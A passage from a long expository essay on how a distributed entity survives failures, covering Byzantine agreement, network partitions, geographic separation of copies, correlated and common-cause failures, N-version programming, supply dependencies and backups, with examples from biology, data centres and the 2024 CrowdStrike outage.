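Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) reply in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that this account is wrong for the physical Internet, whose nodes are routers, the machines that forward data. A router can handle a limited amount of traffic, so one with very many links has little capacity for each. Engineers put such routers at the edge of the network, where they gather traffic from many users with slow connections, and connect the fast routers in the core with a few high-capacity links. Destroying a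 highly connected router therefore cuts off some local users but has little effect on anyone else.

To test this, they built small model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were arranged differently. The network laid out like a real backbone carried about 118 times as much traffic as the one with hubs at its centre. Even after substantial damage, it performed better than the intact hub network. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because one studies a map of organisations and the other a map of machines. The number of links a node has is a poor guide to its importance unless we also know where it sits in the network and what it carries.

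Layout can also protect networks that do rely on hubs. *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks* (2011) identifies an "onion-like" arrangement that resists attacks on hubs. The best-connected nodes form a core, surrounded by rings of nodes with progressively fewer links. Nodes in the same ring have many links to each other, so the rings stay connected when the core is lost.

According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's more serious weakness is its vulnerability to parts that "fail on", meaning they keep running but do harm. Its rules for exchanging data allow for a machine that disappears, so the rest of the network routes around it. A hijacked machine stays connected and uses the same rules to spread viruses or flood other machines with traffic.

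### Agreement despite faulty nodes

A faulty node that keeps running can send different messages to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, even if some generals are traitors.

Three generals can't be sure of carrying out a common order if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. A can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or B is lying, so A has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. For the same reason, B has to obey if the commander orders B to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sent both orders, A attacks while B retreats.

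Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he receives. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same set of versions and reach the same decision.

In general, more than two-thirds of the nodes must work correctly for the group to reach agreement. *The Lamport, Pease, and Shostak Algorithm*, in *Dr. Dobb's*, gives the condition as n > 3m, where n is the number of nodes and m the number of faulty ones. Twenty nodes can therefore agree with up to six faulty. If each node had an independent 0.1 chance of being faulty, more than six would be faulty about 0.24 per cent of the time. That figure would not apply if every node had the same flaw, because their faults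 would no longer be independent.

Agreement also takes a lot of communication. The original algorithm needs one round of relaying messages for each traitor it has to tolerate. Four generals with one possible traitor exchange 9 messages, seven with two exchange 156, and ten with three exchange 3,609. Unforgeable signatures remove the two-thirds requirement, because a traitor can no longer misreport what somebody else wrote. Lamport and colleagues show that loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

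### Autonomy in a divided network

A node that only carries out instructions stops being useful when the instructions stop. To continue alone, it needs its own power, programs and data, and permission to act. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch used the phrase "redundancy of potential command" for an arrangement he saw in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. Control moves between points from moment to moment, so none is permanently in command.

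Giving every node this freedom creates a problem when the network splits. In funkervogt's design, a backup switches on as soon as it loses contact with its partner, "perhaps because it was destroyed". But a cut cable also breaks contact, and then the original and the backup would both be running, doing the same job and building up different memories. Waiting longer before switching on would prevent some of these mistakes, especially where signals take a long time to arrive, but waiting alone can't show whether the partner has been destroyed or is only out of contact.

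The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that a divided network must give up either consistency or availability, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of this in 2002. Consistency means that every reader sees the latest change, and availability means that every working node answers every request. For example, two nodes might both record a bank balance of £100 when the connection between them fails. A customer then withdraws £100 at one node, and somebody asks the other for the balance. If the second node answers £100, the system is inconsistent. If it waits for an update from the first, it is unavailable.

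A common way to protect consistency is to let a group of nodes act only if it contains more than half of the total. Two separated groups can't both have a majority, so they can't both act. However, this rule can also force surviving nodes to stop. Suppose each of twenty nodes holds a complete copy of the entity and has a 0.1 chance of failing. The chance of losing every copy is 1 in 10^20, but the chance of losing ten or more, which leaves the rest without a majority, is about 7 in a million. The entity would then have up to ten perfect copies but would do nothing until someone intervened.

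If the losses come slowly, the working nodes can vote to remove each failed node, so that the number needed for a majority falls as the entity shrinks. A sudden attack leaves no time for this. An entity that values survival above all could let every fragment carry on alone and reconcile the results later. Some records, such as lists that only grow, are easy to merge, but conflicting decisions are harder to reconcile. After a long separation, the fragments may have become separate entities.

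### What a flatworm fragment needs

Planarians, a group of flatworms, can survive being cut into pieces. In species that regenerate well, a severed head grows a new body and the body grows a new head, usually within a couple of weeks. The biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan reported in 1898 that a piece about 1/279 of a worm's volume could grow into a whole animal.

A piece of a planarian can regrow into a whole worm only if it contains neoblasts, the stem cells that supply the worm's new tissue. These cells lie through most of the body, and each carries the full genome, so nearly every piece has the cells and genetic information needed to rebuild the worm. In 2011, Daniel Wagner, Irving Wang and Peter Reddien transplanted single neoblasts into worms whose own stem cells had been killed by radiation. Some of the worms recovered and could regenerate again.

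The fragment also needs a way to detect which parts are missing. Chemical signals, many of them from muscle cells, mark position along the body, so a wound facing the front normally grows a head and a wound facing the back grows a tail. These local signals can fail, and Morgan found that very short pieces sometimes grew a head at each end. Finally, the fragment needs enough stored material to live on. A piece without a mouth can't eat, so it consumes and reshapes its own tissue until it grows one.

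The pharynx, the muscular tube through which a planarian feeds, shows the difference between a working part and a copy. It can keep making swallowing movements after it is cut from the body. But it contains no neoblasts, so it never grows into a worm and soon dies. The rest of the worm grows a new pharynx.

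## Distance between the parts

How far apart an entity's parts need to be depends on how far a single disaster reaches. For example, any fragment of a planarian may be able to rebuild the worm, but if all the fragments are in one dish and it dries out, they all die. Keeping them in separate dishes helps only if whatever dries out one dish leaves another wet.

### How far is far enough

Suppose that each disaster of some kind destroys everything within a radius r, and that disasters strike at random over a wide area. An entity keeps two copies a distance d apart. A disaster destroys both only if its centre lies within r of each, so it has to fall where two circles overlap. Of the disasters that destroy the first copy, the share that also destroy the second is

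(2/π) × [arccos(x) − x√(1 − x²)], where x = d/(2r).

If each disaster destroys everything within a radius r, the share of disasters hitting one copy that also hit the other depends on the distance d between them. This share is 69 per cent when d is half of r, 39 per cent when d equals r, and zero once d reaches 2r, so the copies need to be a full diameter apart. If the radius is 100 kilometres, a disaster hits any given place once in 1,000 years, and the owner replaces lost copies every year, copies 100 kilometres apart will both be lost about once in 2,600 years on average. Copies 200 kilometres apart will both be lost about once in a million years. Moving them 10,000 kilometres apart adds no protection against this hazard, though it may help against a wider one.

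Real disasters have ragged edges, so the distances below are only rough guides.

| Hazard | Reach | Separation that escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Building fire | One site, sometimes its neighbours | A few kilometres, or tens where wildfires spread |
| Large earthquake | Hundreds of kilometres; a tsunami can cross an ocean | About 1,000 kilometres, with one site well above the sea |
| Regional war | The range of the weapons, often 1,000 kilometres or more | Another continent, in a country outside the war |
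| Power-grid collapse | Up to the whole connected grid | A separate grid, or an independent power supply |
| Severe solar storm | Worldwide, usually worst nearer the poles | No distance on Earth is certain to be enough |
| Impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid | Worldwide | Another planet, or a well-stocked shelter far from the crater |

Distance in kilometres is sometimes a poor measure of whether one event could disable two parts. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed on 28 April 2025, Barcelona and Lisbon both lost power, though they are about 1,000 kilometres apart. Toulouse, on the French side of the grid, kept its power though it is only about 250 kilometres from Barcelona. Solar storms damage power systems mainly by driving currents through long transmission lines, so equipment with its own power supply may be safer than equipment farther away on a vulnerable grid. Some causes,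 such as a shared software fault or an agreement among governments to disable computers everywhere, are not limited by geography.

### Failures inside and between data centres

Large computer systems offer a way to measure how often parts fail together. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) reports on a year of failures in Google's main storage system, across tens of clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines in one building or a group of neighbouring buildings. The researchers defined a burst as a group of failures that happened within two minutes of each other. About 37 per cent of failures were part of a burst of at least two machines, compared with the 8 per cent expected if failures were unrelated. Larger bursts tended to affect machines in the same racks, where machines often share a network switch or power cable.

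Ford and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate how long a piece of data would stay available, on average, under different arrangements. An interruption in their model need not mean permanent loss. Converted from days to years, the estimates are as follows:

| Arrangement | If machines failed independently | With the failures Google observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies in one cluster | 3.7 million years | 19,000 years |
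| Four copies in one cluster | 7.5 billion years | 380,000 years |
| Two copies in each of two clusters | no estimate | 30 million years |

With the observed failures, a fourth copy makes the average time to failure about 20 times longer, compared with about 2,000 times if machines failed independently. Moving two of the four copies to a distant data centre makes it another 77 times longer. Repairs between the two centres would need only 6.8 megabytes of traffic a day for each petabyte stored. But the model assumes that the centres fail independently, which would be false if they shared a power plant or a network link.

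Fast repair is much less useful against bursts than against single failures. Ford and colleagues found that, for one coded arrangement, cutting repair time by 90 per cent reduced unavailability by only 6 per cent once they included correlated failures. Delaying repairs is still dangerous. An owner whose code can tolerate four missing pieces should start repairs after the first failure. Waiting until three have failed is a mistake because, as *correlated failures* (2021) on DSHR's Blog explains, failures cluster in time, so a fourth and fifth may well follow before the repair is finished.

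A year of records from one company can't reveal much about disasters that happen once in a century. Perspectives' *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a commentary on the Google study, makes this objection and notes that two thousand years of history would not have predicted the attack on the World Trade Center.

### When a war reached the data centres

A war in 2026 tested a common way of separating data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides each region into "availability zones". Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, and a region should keep running if it loses one zone. According to Amazon, the zones in a region are many kilometres apart but all within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance is enough to stop a fire or local flood from affecting every zone, but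 too short to protect them from a war.

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

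Even a copy in each country would not have been safe, because Abu Dhabi and Manama, Bahrain's capital, are more than 400 kilometres apart but were in range of the same weapons. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that AWS advised its customers to consider moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Most customers with data in Bahrain moved it before the region failed in April. In a war, unlike with independent failures, the first loss is a strong warning of the second, and here customers had about a month to act on it.

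A distant site can still fail if it depends on a central one. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted some services in undamaged buildings in other parts of the world, because those services needed to contact servers in Virginia.

After the strikes, the UAE considered replacing a planned five-gigawatt AI campus with data centres spread across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). An attacker would have to hit more targets, but all of them would still be within range. Moving data abroad gives better protection, but some governments and companies want to keep legal control of it. An Oracle executive quoted in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) described a "digital embassy", a national cloud that can move to another country while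 staying under its home country's authority. He added that Oracle was reluctant to reveal where all its Gulf sites were. Secrecy can help against an attacker who chooses targets, since distance alone may only give them more sites to hit.

### Widespread groups in the fossil record

Animals provide a much longer record than data centres. Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, analysed fossils of invertebrates that lived on the sea floor over about 500 million years. They found that for most of that time, genera (groups of closely related species) with wide geographic ranges were more likely to survive, even after accounting for the number of species in each genus and how common its members were.

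Mass extinctions weakened this advantage. Payne and Finnegan suggest that global environmental changes affected similar animals everywhere at once. In the two-circle calculation, this corresponds to a disaster wider than the distance between the populations.

Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, later tested the result separately in five classes of animals, covering 6,562 genera: bivalves, gastropods, trilobites and two classes of brachiopods, which are shelled animals that look like clams. They measured a genus's range as the greatest distance between its known fossils in each period, and corrected for gaps in the fossil record. In ordinary periods, a narrow range strongly raised the risk of extinction in all five classes. During the five largest mass extinctions, the effect was weaker in every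 class, and in the trilobites and both brachiopod classes it was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a change is less firm in the brachiopods, because a model with the same effect in all periods fitted their data best.

A wide range may still help in a mass extinction. *Extinction and the spatial dynamics of biodiversity* (Jablonski, 2008) found that many traits stopped predicting survival in mass extinctions, but that wide-ranging clades (groups that share a common ancestor) still did better. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review by Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), concludes that range mattered in at least some mass extinctions, but far less than in normal times. Even the asteroid impact 66 million years ago affected some places more than others, and sea urchins suffered worse losses near the crater at Chicxulub in Mexico.

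These studies show that range and survival are correlated, but they don't show that distance causes all of the benefit. Old genera have had more time to spread. A genus that tolerates many environments may also spread more widely and survive more kinds of change, even if its populations don't rescue each other. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* (Heim and Peters, 2011) links both range and longevity to the variety of environments a genus occupied within a region. This suggests that an entity may benefit as much from putting its parts in different surroundings as from putting them far apart.

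### Recolonisation and shared bad years

Distant populations can also rescue each other by recolonising places where one has died out. Ecologists call a set of populations linked in this way a metapopulation. In 1969, the ecologist Richard Levins described one with a simple equation. Let p be the fraction of suitable sites that are occupied, e the rate at which local populations die out, and c the rate at which occupied sites send out successful colonists. Then

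dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep.

The first term is the rate at which empty sites gain a population, and the second is the rate at which occupied sites lose one. If c is greater than e, the fraction of occupied sites settles at 1 − e/c. With c at 0.5 a year and e at 0.2, about 60 per cent of the sites are occupied at any time, even though each population lasts only five years on average. If c falls below e, the whole metapopulation dies out.

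Levins's equation assumes a very large number of sites whose populations die out independently. With a limited number, they can all empty in the same year. Suppose there are ten sites, each with a 20 per cent chance of losing its population in a given year, and that survivors refill every empty site before the next year. If the losses are independent, all ten sites empty in the same year about once in 10 million years.

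Now suppose that one year in ten is bad everywhere. In a bad year each population has a 92 per cent chance of dying out, and in other years a 12 per cent chance. The average risk to each population is still 20 per cent a year, but all ten die out in the same year about once in 23 years. Adding ten more populations extends the average wait to only about 53 years. If the losses were independent, the same addition would make the wait 10 million times longer.

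The Glanville fritillary, a butterfly in Finland's Åland islands, lives in a network of about 4,000 small meadows. In most years some local populations die out and butterflies from elsewhere establish new ones. The drought of 2018 affected the whole archipelago at once, and the butterfly's numbers fell about tenfold. The metapopulation survived, but the few kilometres between meadows had given it little protection.

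Recolonisation also limits how far apart the sites can be. Colonists have to reach an empty site before the remaining populations die out too. But populations close enough to exchange colonists easily often share weather and diseases. A few distant refuges can help if occasional travellers reach them, even when most recolonisation happens between neighbours. Data centres face a similar choice, but data can travel between distant sites much faster than animals can.

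### The cost in delay

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal needs at least 100 milliseconds to get there and another 100 to return. Real cables take indirect routes, which adds delay. Mars is between about 55 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal travelling through space takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach it.

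| Separation | Shortest round trip | Most changes if each must wait for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilometres of fibre | 1 millisecond | 1,000 a second |
| Far side of the Earth | 200 milliseconds | 5 a second |
| Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 10 an hour |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 32 a day |

The last column applies when every change depends on the one before, as it might in a bank account or a chain of thought. An entity can send many unrelated changes together, so its total capacity can be far higher. The table also helps explain why operators keep zones close together. Zones within 100 kilometres of each other can confirm each change before the system accepts it, with little effect on speed.

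The alternative is to carry on without waiting and let the distant copy lag behind. If the Earth vanished, a copy on Mars with a continuous connection would lack only the last 3 to 22 minutes of changes. This is a small loss for an archive, so delay is a weak argument against distant copies that only store information.

Delay is a much greater problem for parts that have to make decisions together. In the original algorithm for the Byzantine generals, twenty nodes need seven rounds of messages to tolerate six traitors. With nodes on opposite sides of the Earth, this takes at least 0.7 seconds. With nodes on both Earth and Mars, it could take more than two and a half hours, so the two groups would have to settle urgent matters separately.

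Space agencies already have to let their machines make some decisions alone. Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover around a rock in real time, so controllers send a plan and the rover avoids obstacles by itself. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for around two weeks. A relay in another orbit could maintain contact, but its messages could not travel faster than light. If part of an entity were on Mars, that part would need the ability and the authority to respond to an emergency alone.

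### Settlements beyond Earth as insurance

The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, among others, have argued that humanity should settle other worlds so that no disaster on Earth can end the species. This is the case for distance applied to the largest hazards, and its strength depends on which hazards are most likely.

Let a be the chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth but spares a settlement on Mars. Let b be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on both planets, and m the chance that the settlement dies out from its own causes. If either planet can repopulate the other within the century, the settlement reduces the risk of extinction from about a + b to about am + b. Suppose a + b is 1 per cent and m is 10 per cent. The risk then falls to 0.19 per cent if nine-tenths of the original risk is confined to Earth, but only to 0.91 per cent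 if one-tenth is.

Distance protects most clearly against asteroids, because an impact on Earth would leave a settlement on Mars untouched. But impacts as large as the one at Chicxulub happen only about once in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. If human technology causes most of the danger, settlers may carry more of the risk with them. Hostile software could reach Mars in minutes, and a war on Earth could spread there along with its weapons and alliances. A deadly disease would be less likely to reach Mars, because most infections would become apparent during a journey of six months or more.

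Settlement could also create new dangers. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would make a catastrophe more likely. He worries, among other things, that the technology for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one towards it. In the calculation above, such dangers raise a or b, and a large enough increase would cancel the benefit of the second planet.

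Shelters on Earth offer some of the same protection for much less money. After a large impact, Earth would still have breathable air, oceans and normal gravity. Mars has none of these, and settlers there would have to get water from ice. A sealed, well-stocked underground shelter could therefore help people survive many disasters, including some epidemics. Mars has a clear advantage only if a disaster makes the whole Earth uninhabitable for longer than the shelters can last, or if an enemy can find and destroy all the shelters.

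A settlement also has to survive without supplies from Earth. Musk has suggested that a self-sustaining city on Mars might need about a million people, but nobody has built even a small settlement there to test the estimate. Until the settlers could make their own medicines, computer chips and spare parts for the machines that supply their air, the settlement would depend on Earth rather than being an independent copy, and a disaster on Earth would kill the settlers too once the parts ran out.

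## Failures that strike every copy at once

Extra copies protect an entity against separate accidents, but not against a cause that destroys all of them together. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, and that a shared cause with a 0.01 per cent yearly chance destroys every copy. The owner replaces failed copies at the end of each year. If μ is the first risk and c the second, the chance of losing everything in a year is

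c + (1 − c)μ^N,

and the entity's average lifetime is 1 divided by that chance.

| Copies | Average lifetime without the shared cause | Average lifetime with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 99 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 9,900 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 9,999 years |
| 10 | 10^20 years | 10,000 years |

The second copy makes the average lifetime about fifty times longer, and the third doubles it. All further copies together add only about 1 per cent, because the average lifetime can't exceed 1/c, or 10,000 years. The shared cause becomes the larger danger once μ^N is smaller than c, at about log(c)/log(μ) copies. A much rarer shared cause raises this number of copies only slightly. If it struck once in a billion years, five copies would give the entity 91 per cent of its maximum average lifetime.

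An owner with three copies gains fewer than 90 years by halving each copy's own risk, but about 9,700 by halving the shared risk. The shared risk is much harder to measure, because the owner regularly sees single copies fail but may never see them all fail at once. After T years without a total loss, the owner can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the shared risk is below about 3/T a year. At that confidence, a century without a total loss rules out only shared risks above about 3 per cent a year, which is 300 times the 0.01 per cent in the example.

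### The beta-factor model

Engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear safety systems. It starts with q, the chance that a single component fails for any reason. A share β of those failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest are independent. The chance of losing all N components is then approximately

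βq + [(1 − β)q]^N.

With q = 0.01, β = 0.05 and three copies, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the chance of total loss is about 1 in 2,000. If all failures were independent, it would be 1 in a million, so a shared portion of 5 per cent makes total loss about 500 times more likely.

The formula also implies a limit on how much redundancy can help. A single component fails with probability q, and even an unlimited number of components all fail together with probability βq, so redundancy can make the group at most 1/β times as safe as one component. That is 20 times as safe when β is 0.05 and 5 times when β is 0.2. Making the group safer than this requires reducing β or q.

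Joint failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough of them to measure β directly. The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating it. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that the beta factor model allows only for the failure of single components or of the entire group. The more detailed alpha model gives a separate probability to each number of components failing together.

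Suppose that in the example above, four in five of the shared failures that hit a copy also hit just one of the other two, and the remaining one in five hit both. The chance of losing all three copies then falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 9,400, which is still more than 100 times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so an input that makes one fail normally makes them all fail. In 1978, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system accepts the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions should rarely fail on the same input.

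Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which examines simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

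The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only 127 inputs.

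Separating the programmers did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same input about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some programmers made the same mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected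 after an earlier experiment.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with 23 AI models, each writing the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

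The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

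Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting also can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419.

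An entity that needs only one surviving version can survive more failures at once than one that needs a correct majority. No input caused more than eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions to fail. If each wrong answer had destroyed the version that gave it, at least 19 would have survived any single input.

### A crop and a software update

By 1970, about 85 per cent of the maize grown in the United States had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Plants with this "Texas" cytoplasm produce no fertile pollen, so seed companies didn't have to remove tassels by hand to stop plants from pollinating themselves. Farmers grew many different hybrids, but most had inherited this cytoplasm, which made them unusually sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

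The fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop that year, and some southern farms lost nearly everything. The apparent variety of the hybrids gave no protection against a weakness they shared. Maize was never close to extinction, because breeders still had seed with other types of cytoplasm. Within about two years they had replaced most of the vulnerable seed, and companies went back to removing tassels.

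A faulty software update exposed a similar weakness on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike regularly sends files to its Falcon software to help it detect new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that its engineers had defined one type of file with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no trouble at first because earlier files accepted anything in the last field. The new file required a specific value there, and Falcon crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

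CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had reached enough machines to disrupt hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Distance did not protect the machines, because they all received the file over the internet. But CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running macOS or Linux did not crash, because Falcon does not use that file on them.

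The CrowdStrike outage was temporary, and about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online ten days later. Recovery was slow because many machines could not restart normally, so a technician had to delete the faulty file from each one. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a small group of machines receives each file first and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. The machines therefore differ for a short time, so a bad file can crash only the first group. However, the last machines wait longer for protection against a new attack.

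### What diversity buys and what it costs

When an entity's copies use different designs, a cause that would have destroyed every copy may destroy only some of them. The benefit depends much less on how different the designs look than on how often the same cause wipes out all of them. Suppose an entity has two designs, with several copies of each, and each design faces a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of losing all its copies to a shared cause. If only one in a hundred of those causes affects both designs, and survivors of either design can rebuild the other within a year, the average lifetime rises from 10,000 years with one design to about a million. If one in ten affects both, it rises only to about 100,000.

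Eubanks describes a game that shows how diversity can save a population. On each turn, every member chooses whether to play. Playing prolongs a member's life on a good turn but kills it on a bad one. Suppose that every odd-numbered turn is good until turn 999, which is bad. If all the members play on every odd turn, they all die on turn 999, but if some happen to skip that turn, they survive and can repopulate. The drawback is that members that often skip turns also miss many good ones, which would have prolonged their lives.

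Using different designs also costs more money. Shape of Code notes that producing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as producing one, though AI systems have made each version much cheaper. Different designs may also need different spare parts and people with different skills. Each new design brings its own faults, so part of the entity may fail more often even though the whole fails less often.

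Comparing two versions can reveal a mistake, but it doesn't show which version is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems where detecting a mistake is enough. On the Airbus A310, the controls for the slats and flaps disconnect if two programs disagree, because the crew can still land safely by other means. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red. An entity that can't safely stop needs a third version or another way to tell which answer is right.

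Teams that work separately may still make the same mistakes, so Knight and Leveson doubt that designers can rely on chance to make versions different enough. Hardware engineers instead look for causes that could each disable several parts, then change the design to remove those causes. In the case of the maize, a breeder looking for shared features would have learned more by examining the cytoplasm than by counting hybrids.

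### Energy, parts and people

Copies that differ in design, location and ownership may still depend on the same supplies. The four properties usually said to make an entity practically immortal don't cover this dependence. Besides at least one surviving copy, the entity needs energy, spare parts, a way to make more parts, and someone or something to do the repairs. If all the copies depend on one source for any of these, adding copies doesn't remove the risk of losing that source.

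Losing a supply is usually less sudden than losing the copies. Reserves protect an entity if they last longer than the interruption, so a data centre with three days of fuel can run through a two-day blackout. Some parts of an entity need much smaller reserves than others. An archive on unplugged disks needs no electricity, so it can outlast a blackout that stops every working copy.

If manufacturing stops for good, stockpiling complete copies is a weak substitute for replacing them. If each copy has a 1 per cent risk of failing each year, the last of ten fails after about 290 years on average, and the last of a hundred after only about 520, because this average time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

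In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's hard disks and the motors inside them. Worldwide shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year, and prices rose sharply. Backups on other continents escaped the flooding, but replacing a failed disk there became more expensive. AI systems depend on advanced computer chips, whose factories are even more concentrated.

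People may also lose the knowledge needed to make a part. In the 2000s, the American government found that it could no longer produce Fogbank, a material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The original plant had closed, few records of the process remained, and most of the people who understood it had retired or left. The surviving samples did not contain all the information needed to make more. Restoring production took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

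Living things can share dependencies too. One species of louse lived only on California condors. It appears to have died out in the 1980s, when keepers trying to save the last birds treated them for parasites. Living on many condors protected the louse species from the death of any one bird, but all the lice depended on the same host species and then on the same keepers.

### Duplicating the copy-management system

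An entity's own maintenance can also make every copy fail at once, so Sandberg and Armstrong propose several independent management systems. Whether this helps depends on how much authority each system has.

Suppose that each manager has a 1 per cent yearly chance of ceasing to work and another 1 per cent chance of trying to replace every good copy with a corrupted one. The managers fail independently, and the owner repairs them every year. The risks then depend on how many managers must approve a replacement:

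| Rule | Yearly chance that replacement stops | Yearly chance of a harmful replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One manager acts alone | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three can act | 1 in a million | 3% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 1 in a million |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If any manager can act alone, adding managers makes a harmful replacement more likely. Requiring all of them to agree lets one broken manager stop all repairs. A majority rule reduces both risks, but it still depends on a correct vote count.

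Sandberg and Armstrong propose a tree in which each manager looks after only its own branch of copies, so a faulty manager can't damage the other branches. If each of three managers had a 1 per cent chance of ruining its branch in any year, and their failures were independent, they would ruin all three branches in the same year about once in a million years.

That figure holds only if the managers have different weaknesses. If 5 per cent of their failures came from a shared cause, the beta-factor calculation would apply and all three branches would fail together about once in 2,000 years. The higher system that replaces ruined branches also needs protection, because its power to replace any branch would also let it damage all of them. Sandberg and Armstrong find no further advantage in expanding the tree once outside dangers and flaws in the overall design become the main risks.

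## Backups and restoration

A backup helps an entity survive only if someone or something can restore a working copy from it. The owner has to record the entity's state, store the record, notice when the working copy fails, find an intact backup, rebuild the entity from it and start it. If each of these six steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, restoration works only 74 per cent of the time.

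### What goes wrong at each step

A backup starts to go out of date immediately. With one backup a day, an accident at a random time destroys half a day's changes on average. A backup may also contain damage. If a company keeps each daily backup for thirty days, and a fault corrupts its accounts for forty days before anyone notices, every backup it still has contains the corruption. Copying records at different times can cause errors too. If a program copies the sender's bank account just before a £100 transfer and the recipient's just after it, the backup shows the same £100 in both.

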